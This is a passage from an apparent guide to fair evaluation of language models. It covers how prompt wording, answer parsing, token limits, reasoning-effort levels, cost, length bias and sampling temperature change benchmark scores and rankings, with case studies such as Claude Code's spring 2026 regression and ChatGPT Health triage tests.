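The interaction alone isn't enough to settle the matter, just as the gain from reading aloud wasn't. A may have been trained on these same problems in its preferred format, so that the format helps it recall the answers. Its score would then rise in the same way, for a reason unrelated to mathematics. An evaluator can investigate this by reading the replies and by trying both formats on newly written problems. Which score to use also depends on the purpose. For a developer whose software accepts only the leaderboard's format, following that format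 is part of the job, and 60 is the right score.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In some ways models are much easier to study than pupils. A pupil can't take the same test fresh a second time, which is why PISA needed random groups and could estimate only the average shift for each group. A model reached through a plain API doesn't tire or remember earlier requests, so an evaluator can run every model on every question under every setting and measure each model's own shift directly. If a chat product remembers past conversations, the evaluator has to turn that feature off or use a new account.

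Linking, or converting a model's score from one setting to another, is often unnecessary because the evaluator can run the model again under the second setting. Conversion is needed only when a rerun is impossible, for example because a company has withdrawn the model or published a score from a private harness.

Score conversions between settings are also much less reliable for models than for pupils, because there are so few models to learn from. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models under two settings and finds that the second raises scores by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points in the gain between models. For an eleventh model, the 95% prediction range runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11. If a rival model is only a few points away, adding 4 points to the eleventh model's score would be little better than a guess.

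Even that range is optimistic, because it assumes the ten models are a random sample from the same population as the eleventh. Evaluators choose models because they are popular, new or cheap to run, and models from one company often share training data and methods, so ten models may provide much less information than ten independent cases. PISA also has the advantage of comparing countries. Each country's average covers thousands of pupils, whose individual reactions to the computer largely cancel out. A comparison of two models has no such averaging, so an unusual reaction by either model directly affects the result.

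Models can also change without notice, as Claude Code did in April 2026, whereas NAEP's administrators at least knew when their tablets changed. The counterbalanced design partly addresses this problem. If the evaluator alternates between the settings throughout the test period, instead of finishing one before starting the other, a silent update will affect both about equally. Repeating a fixed set of questions at the start and end of the period can show whether an update changed the scores.

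## Choosing the system prompt and answer format

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. On a chemistry question with four options, "Reply with only a letter" makes a model without a separate reasoning phase answer immediately, while "think step by step" lets it write out its working first. A system prompt that calls for caution might lead the model to refuse a question about a toxic compound. If the reply ends "so it must be B, given the second ring", a grading program that looks for a letter alone on the last line will mark it wrong even if B is correct.

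An evaluator needs to separate changes in the model's answer from failures to read it. If the program marks unreadable replies as wrong, the score is

$$\text{score} = r \times a$$

where $r$ is the share of replies that the program can read and $a$ is the accuracy among those. Suppose a new template lowers a score from 80% to 60%. Accuracy may have fallen from 80% to 60%, or the program may have stopped recognising a quarter of the replies. The score alone can't tell these apart.

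### Wording effects and rigid scoring

In 2023, Melanie Sclar, Yejin Choi and colleagues reported that superficial changes to a prompt's format could produce large differences in accuracy. Rankings can change too. Relabelling the options from letters to numbers reversed the order of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*

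Hua and colleagues suspected that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Where they could, they scored the replies both by conventional rules and with another language model, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. The table shows the average agreement between the model rankings under different templates. A value of 1 means the order never changed. Each row covers four models, except the MATH row, which covers seven.

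| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH supports their case well. Its conventional scorer already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the rankings were stable under both methods. The three multiple-choice tests at the top are harder to interpret, because conventional scoring there compares the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of grading a written reply. Switching to a judge therefore also changed how the models answered, so the improvement can't all be attributed to more accurate grading.

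Some sensitivity remained. On GPQA-Diamond, an agreement of 0.50 means the order of the four models still changed often. When human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 of the questions under all 12 templates, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict every time. The average can stay steady while individual answers change because the changes cancel out. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found this in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, where they ran GPT-4o 100 times on each question. Replacing "please answer" with "I order you to answer" raised its accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, by up to 60 points, but made little difference overall. A demonstration on a few chosen questions can therefore show a large prompt effect that disappears on the full benchmark.

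### Reasoning models on short-answer tests

Newer reasoning models seem less sensitive to prompt wording. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort, with different prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. With only 198 questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily produce a 6-point gap.

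The test was also too small to show that prompts don't matter. Showing that takes an equivalence test, which asks whether the difference is reliably smaller than a margin chosen in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference:

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $p_d$ is the share of questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. If $p_d$ is 15% for two prompts, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,300 questions. With 198 questions, the smallest workable margin is about 7 points.

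*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a larger test, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission exam. Eight reasoning models answered them under three prompts: the question alone, a system prompt that described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and an instruction to give only the letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, every comparison passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. One likely reason is that these models reason before they write the visible reply, so asking for only a letter doesn't remove that reasoning.

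But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 98–99%, so their scores had little room to vary. Two small models scored between 57% and 63%, and neither passed any of the equivalence tests. The LSAT result is good evidence that wording hardly matters for a strong reasoning model on questions it can nearly always answer. It is less informative about harder tests or weaker models.

### Small models and agents

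Prompt changes that look trivial can strongly affect small models. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two short classification tasks, sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of sentences. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and task, by 6 to 47 points. On two sets of exam-style questions, the same change moved accuracy by at most about 6 points. They did not test the cause, and some of the loss may come from answers that their program failed to read.

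A model's size was a poor predictor of its robustness to prompt changes. On the sentiment task, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, a model nearly twice as large.

Prompts can also matter a great deal for agents. Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, describe a benchmark in which models answer environmental questions about Spain and Portugal by calling mapping tools. On its 93 main tasks, a new system prompt had these effects:

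| | Old prompt | New prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 48.4% | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.1% | 41.9% | +11.8 |

Gemini was ahead of Haiku by 4 tasks under the old prompt and behind by 6 under the new one. But each score comes from a single run, and Gemini's score on these tasks had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over three runs. If Haiku varies as much, each model's gain from the new prompt has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so both very probably improved. The difference between the gains is 10.8 points with a standard error of about 6.6, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

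The scoring rule helps explain why a prompt can have such a large effect here. The model passes a task only if it passes every check, such as calling the expected tools and giving the right figures. If each task has five independent checks and the model passes each check 80% of the time, it will complete 33% of the tasks. If a clearer prompt raises the pass rate on each check to 87%, it will complete 50%. Two-thirds of the failures in the main experiment came from not calling an expected tool, and a system prompt can direct the model's tool use.

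### Answers that the program fails to read

The test software caused some of the failures on GeoNatureAgent. Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote its tool calls in a format that the software did not recognise, so the software registered no call in 96% of cases. Adding support for that format reduced the figure to 68% and roughly tripled the model's score from 5.7%. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored only 30.1% while passing 85% of the individual checks, but they did not correct it. Rescoring the saved replies would not fix this kind of failure, because the tool never ran and the model had to continue without its result.

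Rescoring works when the reply is the final answer. Singh tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 arithmetic word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, using EleutherAI's library, which has a strict and a flexible rule for finding the answer. The strict rule requires a number straight after a marker, but the model often put a dollar sign in between. Accuracy on the same output was 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the flexible one. Under the strict rule, a model equally good at arithmetic could have scored 33 points higher by writing "18" where Qwen wrote "$18".

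The strict rule rejected 617 replies, so the readable share $r$ was 0.383. Of the 383 readable replies, 232 were correct, which gives an accuracy $a$ of 0.61. Scoring only those replies would have given 61%, about 4 points higher than the score from reading every reply. Discarding unreadable replies can inflate a score because a model may break the format more often on the questions it gets wrong.

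Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own software. They asked their five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge and end with the letter of their answer. The program accepted an answer only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. Scored this way, the models averaged 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", average accuracy rose to 76%, close to the 80% that the models averaged under other prompts. A score below chance strongly suggests that the program is misreading replies, but the same fault could easily go unnoticed if it lowered a score from 80% to 70%.

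Evaluators can prevent many of these failures by telling the model exactly how to reply. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts such as "Respond only with a number" for benchmarks that require an exact match. But a strict format can also influence results. Across the study's 56 benchmarks and 53 models, benchmarks with the same answer format sometimes ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks of the same ability did.

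### Did a forced answer format cause ChatGPT Health's failures?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, February 2026) reported that OpenAI's health product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The product had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses, which came from 16 variants of each of four written cases. Two cases described asthma attacks, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

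According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer warned that the product might hedge more if it could answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that the forced choice could not capture hedged advice. Another reviewer doubted that the cases resembled real patients' messages. The researchers replied that they needed standardised content to isolate the factors they were varying, such as a relative's reassurance. They expected real messages, which are often incomplete, to produce at least as many errors.

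*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. In the first experiment, on a single asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 0–24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter and in every run when they could answer freely. Two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper, based on this experiment alone, attributed the failures to the format.

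The paper's second experiment used the original study's 60 cases and six models, and it changed the paper's conclusion. It varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer separately. Two language models converted the free-text answers to answer letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter | 82% | 17% |
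| Original | free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | letter | 84% | 21% |
| Patient's own style | free text | 79% | 50% |

Here the models did worse on emergencies when they could answer in free text. But every free-text answer counted as under-triage was scored as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". These answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms returned, which a single letter can't represent. When the same models had to give a letter for the same messages, they usually chose D.

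So requiring models to answer with a letter does not explain the failures in general, and the authors withdrew that claim. The requirement made some models look worse on one case but the group look safer across the four emergency cases. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) found similar variation among open models, where multiple choice helped two and hurt a smaller one.

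Neither side has settled how safe ChatGPT Health is. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through the API, not the product itself. They also collected a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often any system misses emergencies. A test of the product should let it ask questions, answer them from a script, and score its final advice.

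### A procedure for prompts and formats

Based on the evidence, prompts seem to need the most effort when the comparison involves agents, small models or open-ended advice that a grader has to fit into categories. For strong reasoning models on short-answer questions, it may be enough to use one clear template and check the results with a second, provided that the scoring program reads every model's replies correctly. The following steps cover both situations.

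1. **Write the prompts before seeing any scores.** For a comparison under common conditions, use the same system prompt, answer format and position of the instruction for every model. An instruction about length is a setting of its own, and so is a system prompt copied from a chat product.
2. **Run a small trial and read the replies marked wrong.** For each model, count the unreadable replies, refusals, cut-off replies and API errors separately. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) follows this practice by recording refusals and API errors apart from unreadable answers. An overall rate of 5% could hide a rate of 10% for one of two models.
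3. **Repair the scoring program and rescore every model.** Fixing it only for the model whose low score looked suspicious would favour that model. If the program missed tool calls, run the affected tasks again.
4. **Use several templates where wording is likely to matter.** Run every model under each one, and report the average margin, its range and the number of templates under which the order flips. If the margin between two models has a standard deviation of 4 points from one template to another, averaging six templates reduces that source of error to about 1.6 points.
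5. **Publish the exact text.** Include the system prompt, every template and the scoring rule, and release the full replies where the benchmark's licence and security allow it. Other people can then apply a different scoring rule without paying to run the models again.

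## Setting answer length and reasoning effort

An instruction to keep answers short can make a model get more questions wrong. A model without a separate reasoning phase works through a problem in its visible answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them. If the prompt allows only a number, it has to produce 408 without writing any intermediate steps.

A reasoning model does this working before the visible answer, so keeping the answer short lowers its performance much less, as the LSAT results suggested. For these models, reasoning effort matters more than answer length. A third setting, the token limit, often applies to both the working and the answer.

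| Setting | What it changes | How it can cause wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity mode or length instruction | the visible answer | removes the working of a model that reasons in its answer |
| Reasoning effort | the working before the answer | the model stops before it has solved or checked the problem |
| Token limit | where the software stops the model | the reply ends before the answer |

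### Token limits

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 arithmetic problems of the GSM8K test set, changing only the token limit between runs.

| Limit (tokens) | Replies cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A cut-off reply isn't always wrong. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of replies finished, yet 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least a tenth of all replies had presumably reached the answer before the software stopped them. A high share of cut-off replies is therefore a sign that the limit may have lowered the score, but not an exact measure of how many points were lost.

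The same limit can hurt one model more than another. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested two small open models on 799 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. They limited the models to either 512 tokens for thinking and answer combined, or 1,500 tokens for the answer with thinking turned off.

| | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
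| Replies cut off, thinking on, 512 tokens | 90.5% | 97.4% |
| Score, thinking on, 512 tokens | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| Score, thinking off, 1,500 tokens | 35.3% | 39.2% |

With thinking on, both models scored below the 11.4% that always answering "A" would have earned. SmolLM3 led by 7 points under the tight limit, a gap far too large to be chance, but the limit cut SmolLM3 off less often than Qwen. With thinking off, Qwen led by 4 points, which could be chance.

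Turning thinking off does not help every model. On GSM8K, two other models in the study, Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-14B, scored 29 and 24 points lower with thinking off than with thinking limited to 512 tokens. Many of the failed replies lacked room for the answer. On questions about people's age and survival, Qwen3-14B scored about 0% when thinking and answer shared 512 tokens, but 40% when the software ended the thinking after 512 tokens and left another 1,500 for the answer. Giving the same answer to every question of a given type would have scored 54%, so the 40% is not evidence of skill, but the increase does show that the token limit caused the near-zero score.

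Even a generous token limit can be too low. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports cut-off rates for eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the limit cut off 7–11% of replies from the four reasoning models and 0.3–7% from the other four. On an easier set of mathematics problems, it cut off less than 1% of each model's replies, so an evaluator who checked only that set would have thought the limit harmless.

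Some evaluators exclude cut-off replies from the score instead of marking them wrong. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) does this. Exclusion avoids penalising a model for a limit that someone else chose, but it can inflate the score because models tend to write the longest replies to the problems that are hardest for them. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and the limit cuts off the other 20, it scores 70% if the cut-off replies count as wrong and 87.5% if they are excluded. Exclusion can also leave very few replies to score. In that study, one model had 7 of its 20 trials left in one condition and none in another.

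Raising the token limit and running the test again is better. Verma recommends raising it on a separate set of items until almost no replies reach it and the score stops rising. The exception is a comparison of models as deployed. If a product cuts replies off at 4,096 tokens, its users get the unfinished answers too, so the evaluator should count them as failures.

A model's score under a tight token limit is also weak evidence of how well it could perform if it were trained to be brief. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 2,048 tokens cut a small Qwen model's average score from 62.4% to 31.9%. Two versions trained to reason briefly used about as many tokens as the limited model and scored 61.0% and 62.3%.

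### Effort levels with the same name

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at most of the effort levels each one offers. These are two of the models' scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with ten attempts at each.

| Effort | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Terra minus Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3% | 79.7% | −72.4 |
| low | 89.7% | 72.3% | +17.4 |
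| medium | 91.3% | 86.3% | +5.0 |
| high | 92.3% | 96.7% | −4.4 |
| extra high | 97.0% | 97.3% | −0.3 |

Sonnet is far ahead at an effort setting of "none", and Terra is clearly ahead at "low". The other three gaps could be due to chance, since there are only 30 problems. The same reversal appears on GPQA-Diamond, where Terra goes from 9 points behind at "none" to 7 ahead at "low". Sonnet probably still reasons in its visible answer when its thinking is off, while Terra mostly answers at once. That would explain the first row, and it would mean that "none" turns off reasoning only in Terra.

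The same level name can mean different amounts of work, as it does for the two versions of Claude Sonnet. The problem is worse across companies because developers build the control in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to an effort keyword in the system prompt, the software for Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget, and Kimi K3 was penalised during training for exceeding a budget. Some levels also have no counterpart in other models. GLM-5.2 offers only none, high and max, so evaluators cannot run it at medium to compare it with GPT-5.6 at the same level.

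*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that a leaderboard showing each model at its strongest effort level can confuse capability with effort, and it accepts comparisons only between models at the same level. The warning is right, but comparing models this way assumes that "high" means the same thing for every model.

The highest effort level isn't reliably the best either. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high and failed eight it had solved. With one run per task, the difference could be chance. More effort can also lead an agent to solve tasks in a different way, so the test may no longer measure the same ability.

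### Defaults and hidden values

Default effort levels differ between developers as well as between versions of Claude Opus. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) found that requests that didn't specify an effort level ran at medium on the GPT-5.6 models, while Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.

A request that states the default effort level may behave differently from one that omits it, although the two should be equivalent. Moon ran Sonnet 5 on AIME 2026 with the level omitted and with it explicitly set to high, the default. Accuracy was 91.3% and 92.7% respectively, too close to tell apart. But the explicit requests cost about 1 cent more each, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. The cause is unknown, though the order may have mattered because Moon always queued the explicit request first. Stating the level is still better, since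 a default can change.

There may also be settings that the evaluator can't see. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer without having supplied it. He took this as evidence that OpenAI places its own text before the developer's (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). Another user had extracted what looked like that text. It set "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and contained the unexplained line "Juice: 64". Willison could not confirm the text, but GPT-5 gave a value of about 3 when he asked about its oververbosity.

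If the text is genuine, GPT-5 already has an instruction to be fairly concise, so leaving the system prompt empty doesn't make the test neutral. The text also includes an instruction to defer to any length the developer asks for, so an evaluator can reduce the problem by stating the same length for every model. The effort level is harder to verify from outside, and some hosts ignore it.

### Comparing at equal cost

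Since the names of the levels don't match, a fair comparison needs another common measure, and for a buyer the obvious one is cost. In Moon's test, with effort left at its default, the results on AIME 2026 were:

| | Correct | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 7.7 cents |
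| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 21.6 cents |

Thirty problems are too few to distinguish the models' accuracies, but each model cost about three times as much as the one above it. The cost per correct answer, in the last column, is convenient but can mislead. A model that is right half the time at 1 cent per attempt costs only 2 cents per correct answer, less than any of these, but it would be useless to someone who can't tell which answers are right.

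A fuller method is to run each model at every level it offers and plot its score against its average cost. A user can also reach any point on the straight line between two levels by sending some questions at one level and the rest at the other. Suppose model A scores 70% at 2 cents and 86% at 10 cents, while B scores 76% at 4 cents and 82% at 12 cents. At a budget of 4 cents, A reaches 74% by mixing its two levels, so B leads by 2 points. At 10 cents, B reaches 80.5% by mixing, so A leads by 5.5 points. The lines cross at 5.6 cents. Knowing this crossing point is more useful to a buyer than knowing either lead, and a comparison at a single level wouldn't show it.

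Cost is an imperfect common measure because prices change and include the company's profit margin, so equal cost doesn't mean equal computation. A researcher studying the models themselves might prefer to count tokens, though a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. People waiting for the answer may care more about time. Sun and colleagues valued users' time at the average American wage and estimated that waiting made up over 80% of the full cost of using Terra on Terminal-Bench.

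Evaluators also have to measure cost at each effort level, because a lower level isn't always cheaper for an agent. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning effort as with low effort, because it made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and each call added the cost of rereading the growing record.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool complained for weeks that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected how much the model reasoned, remembered or wrote.

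Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high reasoning effort as the default. Some users found it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 the company lowered the default to medium, which in its own tests was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon said the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and an effort selector, but most people stayed on medium, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

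The second change, made on March 26, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from each session that had been idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program discarded earlier reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. Anyone testing Claude Code in short, fresh sessions would also have missed it.

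The third was the length instruction in the system prompt from April 16 to 20. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and the final reply to 100 words unless the task needed more. An agent can reason in the text between tool calls, so the instruction may have limited reasoning as well as style. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew it. The result doesn't show which of the two limits caused the drop.

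The first set of tests could only rule out harm on tasks like those it contained. Adding more kinds of task helps only if the evaluator looks at each result separately, because if one evaluation in ten drops by 3 points and the rest don't change, the average falls by only 0.3 points. Each evaluation also needs enough tasks to detect a drop. If 15% of tasks change outcome between two prompts, an evaluation needs about 1,300 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop.

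Running many evaluations creates the opposite risk. With twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if nothing has changed. The drop in Claude Code is more credible because two models showed it on the same evaluation. The best check would be to repeat the comparison on new tasks of that kind.

None of the three changes affected the API, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 there would have found no decline, even though Claude Code users had a worse product.

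### Does brevity reverse the order of models?

Cutting words harmed Claude Code, but Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that it can help large models. Hakim tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 problems, small models outscored large ones by an average of 28 points. Hakim then tested seven models on those 115 problems using three prompts.

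| Prompt | Three small models | Four large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The large models overtook the smaller ones on the problems from two of the benchmarks. Hakim concludes that large models are more capable but make errors by over-explaining, and that ordinary prompts hide this advantage.

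The result is weaker than it looks, because Hakim chose problems on which large models had done badly. Suppose brevity has no effect, and a large model solves each of a group of problems under 80% of possible wordings. On the problems it failed under one wording, its score with that wording is necessarily 0%, but with a new wording it will be about 80%. Hakim used greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature zero), so rerunning the original prompt largely reproduces the original failures, and only the new prompts give the model a real opportunity to answer differently.

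This can't easily explain the whole result. The small models had benefited from luck on the same problems, so their scores should have fallen under a new prompt, but with the brief one they fell by only 3 points. Brevity may therefore have helped somewhat. The choice of models is another reason for doubt. Hakim picked large models that were especially prone to the problem, and for that reason calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the study's own threshold of 70 billion for a large model.

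The prompts also differed in what they asked for. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, which supplied 68 of the 115 problems, the original prompt gave the question and the word "Answer", while the brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation. Some of the gain may come from replies that were easier for the scoring program to read. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the small models' lead did not shrink. Hakim suggests that reading questions need more elaboration, but the brief prompt for BoolQ allowed more words than the original.

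The two reversals are based on only 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 science problems from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

A better test would run every model on all 1,485 problems under four prompts: one with a length limit, one requesting a fixed answer format, one with both, and one with neither. The key figure would be how much more the length limit helps large models than small ones when the format stays the same. Using all the problems would avoid selection and show whether brevity lowers scores on the rest. A gain of 26 points on 115 problems adds only 2 points to the overall score, and a loss of 2.2 points on the other 1,370 would cancel it. To study problems like those 115, an evaluator could select them using one prompt wording and measure the effect against a second, neutral wording.

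### Length and preference votes

Many rankings depend on which of two answers people or other models prefer, which gives longer answers an advantage. Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The same GPT-4 model answered a set of requests under different prompts, and a language model compared these answers with the model's ordinary ones. The prompted answers won 22.9% of the time when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for verbose ones.

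The bias can also affect how models are trained. Developers train them with reward models, which predict what people will prefer. Hakim suggests that rewards for thoroughness taught large models to write too much.

Style control is a statistical correction for this. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, introduced it in 2024. If $p$ is the chance that A's answer beats B's, the method fits

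$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' strengths, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\beta$, estimated from all the votes together, measures how much voters favor longer answers. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200. The length term is then 0.5, so A would win 62% of the votes even if the two models were equally strong. When Chatbot Arena applied the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

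The correction formula can take away credit that a model earned, because a longer answer may win by including something useful, such as a worked example or a warning. It also estimates how the models would compare at equal length from answers they wrote at different lengths, so it may miss that a model good at long answers is poor at short ones. To test this directly, an evaluator can give both models the same length instruction and collect new votes. The evaluator should also mark the answers for correctness, because voters can prefer a wrong answer.

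## Choosing sampling settings and the number of runs

A model's score can change from one run to the next even when the prompt, answer length and effort level are fixed, because the software usually samples each token at random. Temperature and top-p control that sampling.

A model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where $T$ is the temperature:

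$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has only three tokens to choose from.

| Token | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Sydney | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the tokens' scores, which makes the most likely token even more likely. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the top token instead.

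With a top-p of 0.85 and a temperature of 1, Canberra and Sydney together pass 85%, so the software drops Melbourne and rescales the other two to 73% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra passes 85% alone, so the model always picks it. This assumes that the software applies temperature first. Google Cloud describes the reverse order, in which top-p selects the candidates and temperature then affects the choice among them. In that order, the model would pick Sydney 12% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, so the same settings can give different results on different hosts.

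### Average accuracy and spread between runs

A sampling setting can change a model's average score, the spread of its scores between runs, or both. For example, on a test of two yes-or-no questions, a model at temperature 1 might get the first right 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. It would average 50%, but a single run could score 0%, 50% or 100%. If temperature 0 made the model always give its more likely answer, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The average would still be 50%, but the score would not vary between runs.

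Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found almost the opposite in software-repair agents. They ran three open models in two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developer suggests. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, 60,000 attempts in all. In the nano-agent harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its suggested temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.0 point at both temperatures. Devstral-2's score hardly changed, averaging 63.5% at its suggested temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero.

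In the other harness, R2E-Gym, changing the temperature reversed the ranking of two models. DeepSWE is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding.

| R2E-Gym, average of ten runs | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE minus Qwen | +10.5 | −3.1 |

The 3.1-point gap has a standard error of only about 0.7 points from run-to-run variation, so an unlucky set of runs is unlikely to explain it. A researcher who set both models to temperature zero to make the comparison fair would have concluded that the extra training harmed performance.

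Across the twelve combinations, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 3 points about one time in six, so a 3-point improvement based on one run of each agent is weak evidence of progress.

Results on individual tasks vary much more than the average does. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in six runs on a smaller set of repair tasks, but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, reports that one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the software started from the same state each time.

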